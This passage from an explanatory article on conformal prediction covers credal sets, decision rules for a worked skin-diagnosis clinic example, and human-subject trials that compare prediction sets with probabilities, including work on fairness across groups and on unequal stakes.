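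Cella and Martin applied the idea to conformal prediction in *Validity, consonant plausibility measures, and conformal prediction* (2020). They define the upper probability of a group of outcomes as the largest p-value in the group. The credal set then contains every distribution that stays within these upper limits, or equivalently, every distribution that gives each conformal set at least its stated coverage.

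For this to work, some outcome must have a p-value of 1. *Valid inferential models for prediction in supervised learning problems* (2021) notes that this condition is less straightforward to meet for labels than for numbers. The clinic's largest p-value is only 0.50. One remedy is to raise that p-value to 1, which changes only the empty prediction sets. The new patient's upper probabilities are then 0.10 for melanoma and 0.15 for "eczema or melanoma", so the probability of benign is at least 0.85.

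Caprio, Sale and Hüllermeier show in *Conformal Prediction Regions are Imprecise Highest Density Regions* (2025) that the conformal sets can be recovered from the credal set. The conformal set at level α is the smallest set of outcomes whose lower probability is at least 1 − α. In the clinic example, the lower probability of {benign, eczema} is 0.90 and that of {benign} is 0.85, so the 90% set contains both diagnoses and the 80% set contains only benign.

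Caprio (2025), in *Towards cardinal uncertainty quantification in AI*, suggests that conformal prediction bridges the Bayesian, frequentist and imprecise schools. He adds a theorem that, with a Bayesian predictive density as the score, the conformal region and the corresponding Bayesian region converge as data accumulate. The regions can still differ in finite samples. With about 300 training patients and a bad prior, Fong and Holmes's conformal intervals were 64% longer than the Bayesian ones.

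The credal set is not guaranteed to contain the patient's true probabilities. The model's own forecast for the new patient gives benign a probability of 0.78, below the credal set's minimum of 0.85, so if the model is right, the true probabilities lie outside the set. Cella and Martin do guarantee that the clinic will give an upper probability of 10% or less to some group of diagnoses that includes the true one for at most 10% of patients. This follows from coverage, because the upper probability of any group that includes the true diagnosis is at least that diagnosis's p-value.

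A set that covers the probabilities needs data in which they were observed. *Conformalized Credal Regions for Classification with Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2024) covers the case where each calibration example comes with a distribution over labels, such as the votes of a panel of dermatologists. The method treats the whole distribution as the outcome to predict. Its region contains the new patient's distribution at the chosen rate, provided the examples are exchangeable. This is consistent with the impossibility results for probabilities, which concern clinics that record only one diagnosis per patient. However, the region covers the distribution of the panel's votes, which may differ from the frequency of the disease.

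A credal set can be used to choose an action, however it is interpreted. The cautious rule is to find each action's expected loss under the distribution in the set that is worst for that action, then take the action with the lowest such loss. The worst case for sending the new patient home is 10% melanoma and 5% eczema, with an expected loss of 10.1. The worst case for cream is 10% melanoma and 90% benign.

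| Action | Worst expected loss, new patient | Worst expected loss, another patient with the same 90% set |
|---|---|---|
| Send home | 10.1 | 5.4 |
| Cream | 10.9 | 5.95 |
| Refer | 4.0 | 4.0 |

The patient in the last column has model probabilities of 0.50, 0.46 and 0.04. The 90% set is again {benign, eczema}, but melanoma's p-value is 0.05 instead of 0.10, which halves the worst-case expected loss of sending the patient home. *A Category-Theoretic Analysis of Conformal Prediction* (2025) also makes the point that credal sets can separate cases whose prediction sets are the same size.

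The worst-case rule refers both patients, whereas the max-min rule at α = 0.10 prescribes cream, because it ignores any diagnosis outside the prediction set. A less cautious rule, due to the philosopher Isaac Levi, allows any action that is best under at least one distribution in the credal set. For the new patient, it rules out cream, which has a higher expected loss than sending the patient home under every distribution in the set, and leaves the doctor to choose between sending the patient home and referral. The worst-case rule always gives an answer, but with 19 calibration patients it refers everyone, because melanoma's upper probability is never below 5%.

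## How people decide with prediction sets and with probabilities

So far the clinic's doctor has followed every decision rule exactly. Real people may ignore a prediction set, choose carelessly from it or misjudge a probability, so we need experiments to find out which output helps them more.

### Sets compared with fixed shortlists

In *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024) ran a randomised trial with 450 paid participants and preregistered their main analysis. Each participant did one of three tasks: naming an object in a photograph shown for 0.22 seconds, choosing the emotion in a Reddit comment, or deciding what type of thing a name in a Wikipedia sentence referred to. Participants got either no help, a model's three most probable labels, or a conformal set.

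The researchers first measured how often the three-label lists missed the right answer, then used that rate as the error level for the conformal sets, so both aids had nearly the same coverage. The conformal sets were shorter, averaging 1.7 to 2.5 labels depending on the task, and were longer when the model was less certain.

People were more accurate with conformal sets than with three-label lists in all three tasks (p = 0.01, 0.02 and 0.0008). The gain was 0.4 to 0.7 standard deviations of participants' accuracy. In the emotion task, average accuracy was 59.1% with conformal sets and 55.4% with the lists. Response times showed no consistent pattern.

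The conformal sets could have helped because they were shorter or because their size showed how uncertain the model was, and the trial can't separate these explanations. In a follow-up, another 50 people did the emotion task with conformal sets that averaged 2.77 labels instead of 2.49. Their accuracy was 56.9%, which was 2.2 points lower than the first group's. At each set size they did about as well as the first group, but they saw fewer single-label sets, which people handled best. This suggests that length matters, although the drop in accuracy is only slightly larger than its standard error of about 1.8 points.

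No group saw the model's single best answer, which was right for 67% of the emotions and 91% of the names. People did worse than that on both tasks, whatever help they had. The three-label lists contained the right emotion 94% of the time, so a random choice from the list would have been right 31% of the time. People using these lists chose correctly 55% of the time. They couldn't simply take the model's first choice because the lists didn't show the model's ranking or probabilities. The trial is good evidence that conformal sets make better shortlists than fixed lists, but it did not compare them with single answers or probabilities.

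### Sets compared with probabilities

Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2024) compared conformal sets with probabilities in *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*. They asked 600 people to label 16 photographs each, choosing from 1,000 possible labels, and paid them a fixed fee plus $0.25 for every correct label. One group had no help. The others saw the model's top answer with its probability, its top ten answers with their probabilities, or a 95% conformal set ordered by the model's confidence.

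Four of each person's 16 images were ordinary photographs like those the model had learned from. The other 12 had heavy blur, snow or frost added. Overall accuracy was 41% without help, 63% with the top answer, 64% with ten answers and 66% with conformal sets. The three aids differed much more on particular kinds of image:

| Images | Average set size | Top answer | Ten answers | Conformal set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
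| Ordinary, hard, smaller sets | 8 | 56% | 65% | 74% |
| Altered, easy | 17 | 90% | 86% | 80% |
| Altered, hard, smaller sets | 30 | 17% | 36% | 45% |
| Altered, hard, larger sets | 91 | 41% | 30% | 51% |

Prediction sets were the best aid for hard images and the worst for easy altered ones. For the hard altered images with the largest sets, people with no help were 52% accurate, and the sets did not improve on that. The ten-answer display made people less accurate on these images, probably because they trusted it too much, even though it contained the right label for only two of the ten images in that category.

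Users could not use this table to choose a display for each image, because "hard" meant that the model gave the right label a probability below about 49%, which only someone who knows the right label can check. The trial also used equal numbers of easy and hard images. Among 25,000 ordinary images, more than half had conformal sets with at most one label, so with a more typical mix, the set display would have been much more like showing only the top answer.

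The sets had their clearest advantage where the probabilities were unreliable. The model was well calibrated on ordinary images but not on altered ones, while the sets shown to participants contained the right label for at least nine in ten images of every kind. Jessica Hullman, who led the group, explains in a blog post that they would ideally have tested sets whose stated coverage was false, but the coverage held up so well that they would have had to cherry-pick images. The experiment therefore compared unreliable probabilities with sets that had nearly kept their stated coverage. Zhang and colleagues suggest that future work compare conformal sets with recalibrated probabilities.

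Participants did not seem to notice the difference. When asked what they would pay to use the same display again, the three groups gave averages of $1.70 for the top answer, $1.84 for ten answers and $1.78 for sets.

### How people use a set

The value of a prediction set depends on how its reader uses it, and Hullman and colleagues describe several possibilities in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*. A reader might follow the max-min rule, use past frequencies to turn the set back into probabilities, or suppress the uncertainty by picking one member of the set and treating it as the answer.

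*Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification* (2025) simulates that last reader as someone who guesses at random from the set, and contrasts this with an expert who always recognises the right label if the set contains it. For the clinic's new patient, taking the model's probabilities as true, the two would do as follows:

| Prediction set | Expert's chance of being right | Guesser's chance of being right |
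|---|---|---|
| Benign | 78% | 78% |
| Benign, eczema | 95% | 47.5% |
| Benign, eczema, melanoma | 100% | 33% |

Adding diagnoses to the set helps the expert but hurts the guesser. With three-label lists, participants in the emotion task scored 55%, between the 31% for a guesser and the 94% for an expert.

Zhang and colleagues also asked participants how they had done the task. Of those shown prediction sets, about 39% said they looked at the model's suggestions first and then judged them, about 23% said they formed their own idea first, and 10% said they turned to the set only when they had no clue. Many had trouble finding the right label even when it was on the screen. When participants answered wrongly on ordinary images, the set had contained the correct label 60% of the time and the ten-answer display 80% of the time.

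### Making people choose from the set

Requiring people to choose from a prediction set stops them from overruling a good one. *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets* (2023) reports a study in which 2,751 people gave 194,407 labels to 1,200 images. Some had to choose from the set, while others could also pick "Other" and give a label from outside it. People were more likely to be right with smaller sets. Zhang and colleagues interpret the results as showing that people tend to be more accurate when they must choose from the set, if the model is well calibrated.

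A doctor who has to choose from the prediction set {benign, eczema} cannot diagnose melanoma. In *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets*, Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez (2024) define harm as a case that a person would have got right alone but gets wrong because of the system. Suppose the sets leave out the true diagnosis for 10 patients in 100, and the doctor would have recognised it in four of them. If removing wrong options never makes the doctor do worse, the harm rate is 4%. Larger sets would reduce this rate but rule out fewer options. Straitouri and colleagues use conformal risk control to keep the harm rate below a chosen limit, and data from two studies with people confirm that reducing harm also lowers accuracy.

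The same idea can apply to actions. In *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions*, Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) had 1,600 people play a game about containing wildfires. An AI agent narrowed down the moves available at each step, and an algorithm tuned how much choice to leave the player. Players with this support did about 30% better than players without it, and over 2% better than the AI agent alone. The gain over the agent is notable because the agent was far better than unaided players. The study did not test whether showing players the agent's estimates for each move would have worked as well.

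### What people take the guarantee to mean

The most serious misreading of a 95% prediction set is that this particular set has a 95% chance of being right. Jessica Hullman collected errors from papers on medical uses of conformal prediction. The *Nature Medicine* commentary that promised "personalized measures of uncertainty" comes close to this error. It called for medical AI that respects each patient's uniqueness, and proposed using the uncertainty to decide when to bring in a human expert. A clinic that called in an expert only for sets with several diagnoses would be relying on its single-diagnosis sets, which can miss the true diagnosis more often than the stated error level.

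Other papers on Hullman's list expect too much of the nonconformity score or of methods for handling changes in the data. One reader of Hullman's post suggested a safer way to interpret a prediction set with two diagnoses, which is that the model can't classify this patient at the chosen error rate. Hullman accepted this, as long as nobody takes it as a probability for the patient.

The misreading matters little when coverage is similar across set sizes. For the classifier in the image-labelling experiment, Zhang and colleagues report coverage of between 94.6% and 97.8% on ordinary images in every range of set size they list. Someone who gave any set a 95% chance of containing the true label would have been roughly right. Zhang and colleagues also say that nobody yet knows whether users misread conformal coverage in the ways they misread confidence intervals.

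There is some evidence that people respond to the stated coverage. In the trial with three-label lists, Cresswell and colleagues told participants how often the sets contained the right answer. For conformal sets with stated coverage of 94%, 92% and 98%, people chose from the set 95%, 92% and 99% of the time. The researchers suggest that varying set sizes help people see when to trust a set. But people might also have treated the stated coverage as a quota and chosen outside the set about as often as it was supposed to fail. Choosing outside the set helps only when the set is wrong, so someone who can't tell which sets are wrong should always choose from the set.

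### Unequal help for different groups

Prediction sets can help some groups of people or cases more than others. *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact* (Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) reports a second preregistered trial with 600 people. The tasks were to identify someone's occupation from a photograph, to identify it from a short biography, and to recognise the emotion in recorded speech. Some participants saw sets based on a single threshold, and others saw sets with a separate threshold for each age group or gender, which makes coverage equal across groups.

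The researchers measured the benefit to each group by how much the sets raised the odds of a correct answer compared with no help. The table shows how much larger this improvement was for the group that benefited most than for the group that benefited least:

| Task | Gap in benefit, one threshold | Gap in benefit, threshold for each group | Gap in average set size, one threshold | Gap in average set size, threshold for each group |
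|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs, by age | 26% | 51% | 0.75 | 3.16 |
| Biographies, by gender | 12% | 33% | 0.03 | 0.43 |
| Speech, by gender | 1% | 28% | 0.07 | 0.71 |

In every task, equalising coverage across groups widened the gap in how much the prediction sets helped each group. If the model is worse at classifying one group, the only way to raise that group's coverage is to add labels to its sets, and longer sets are less helpful. With a separate threshold for each group, the odds of a correct answer for photographs of older people were 9% lower than with no prediction sets, although the difference was not statistically significant.

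Another group of participants saw sets designed to have a chosen average length, with no conformal guarantee. These sets helped about as much as the conformal ones, so a good shortlist seems to have helped people in these tasks even without the guarantee.

*Beyond Procedure* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) extended the work by replacing the participants with language models. Separate thresholds were less fair in all three tasks, as they were with people, but the size of the effect often differed. For speech, the gap in benefit with separate thresholds was 79% for language models and 28% for people. Language models are therefore useful for ranking methods, but using them does not replicate the trial with new people.

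Liu and colleagues then compared five conformal methods on four tasks. In each task, methods with more equal coverage tended to give less equal benefits, while methods with more equal set sizes tended to give more equal benefits. They recommend grouping labels of similar difficulty and setting a separate threshold for each group. At the clinic, that would mean setting thresholds by group of diagnoses instead of by age band.

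This recommendation assumes that sets are useful because they help people name the right label more often. A doctor who uses the max-min rule relies on coverage instead. If coverage were 95% in one age group and 80% in another, the promised limit on losses could fail for up to 5% of patients in the first group and 20% in the second, even if both groups' sets were equally short.

### Unequal stakes

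The labelling trials scored people by how many answers they got right, which is a weak measure of decisions when some mistakes are worse than others. Among 1,000 patients like the clinic's new one, a doctor who calls every lesion benign and sends everyone home is right 78% of the time, for a total loss of 5,340. A doctor who treats every lesion as a possible melanoma and refers everyone is right only 5% of the time, but has a lower total loss of 4,000.

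A good decision can also have a bad outcome. Sending home a patient with a 1% chance of melanoma is the best choice under the clinic's losses, even if that patient turns out to have it. Hullman and colleagues therefore evaluate a display by how useful its information is for deciding.

Scoring by accuracy also removes the main reason to want probabilities. If every mistake is equally bad, an agent with no other information should choose the most probable label and needs nothing else from the model. In the image-labelling experiment, each correct answer earned the same bonus, so probabilities could help mainly by showing people when to rely on their own judgement.

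No published trial appears to have compared calibrated probabilities with prediction sets from the same model under the same explicit, unequal stakes. The result of such a trial is hard to predict. For example, patients A and B from earlier have melanoma probabilities of 1% and 4%, but the same 90% prediction set, {benign, eczema}. Suppose the clinic sees equal numbers of each and the model's probabilities are right.

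| What the doctor sees and does | Patient A | Patient B | Average expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilities, read correctly | Send home | Refer | 2.70 |
| Set, knowing how often each diagnosis occurs with it | Send home | Send home | 2.87 |
| Set, with the max-min rule | Cream | Cream | 3.29 |
| Probabilities, but reacting to 1% as if it were 4% | Refer | Refer | 4.00 |

Probabilities give the best result for a doctor who reads them correctly and the worst for one who overreacts to small risks. Overreaction is a realistic worry because people tend to give small probabilities too much weight. *Prospect theory*, a psychological account of how people make choices under risk, describes this pattern.

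*Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) argues for testing displayed probabilities on people, because users have to interpret the numbers as the model's designers intended. In two experiments reported in 2026, researchers adjusted calibrated probabilities for the distortions that prospect theory describes. People's decisions then followed the model's predictions more closely, though their reported trust stayed about the same. Neither experiment included prediction sets.

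It is also unknown which row of the table best describes trained doctors, since the trials with prediction sets recruited members of the public. Hullman says that a study of medical decisions would have been better than one on labelling images, but that it is hard to get access to doctors.
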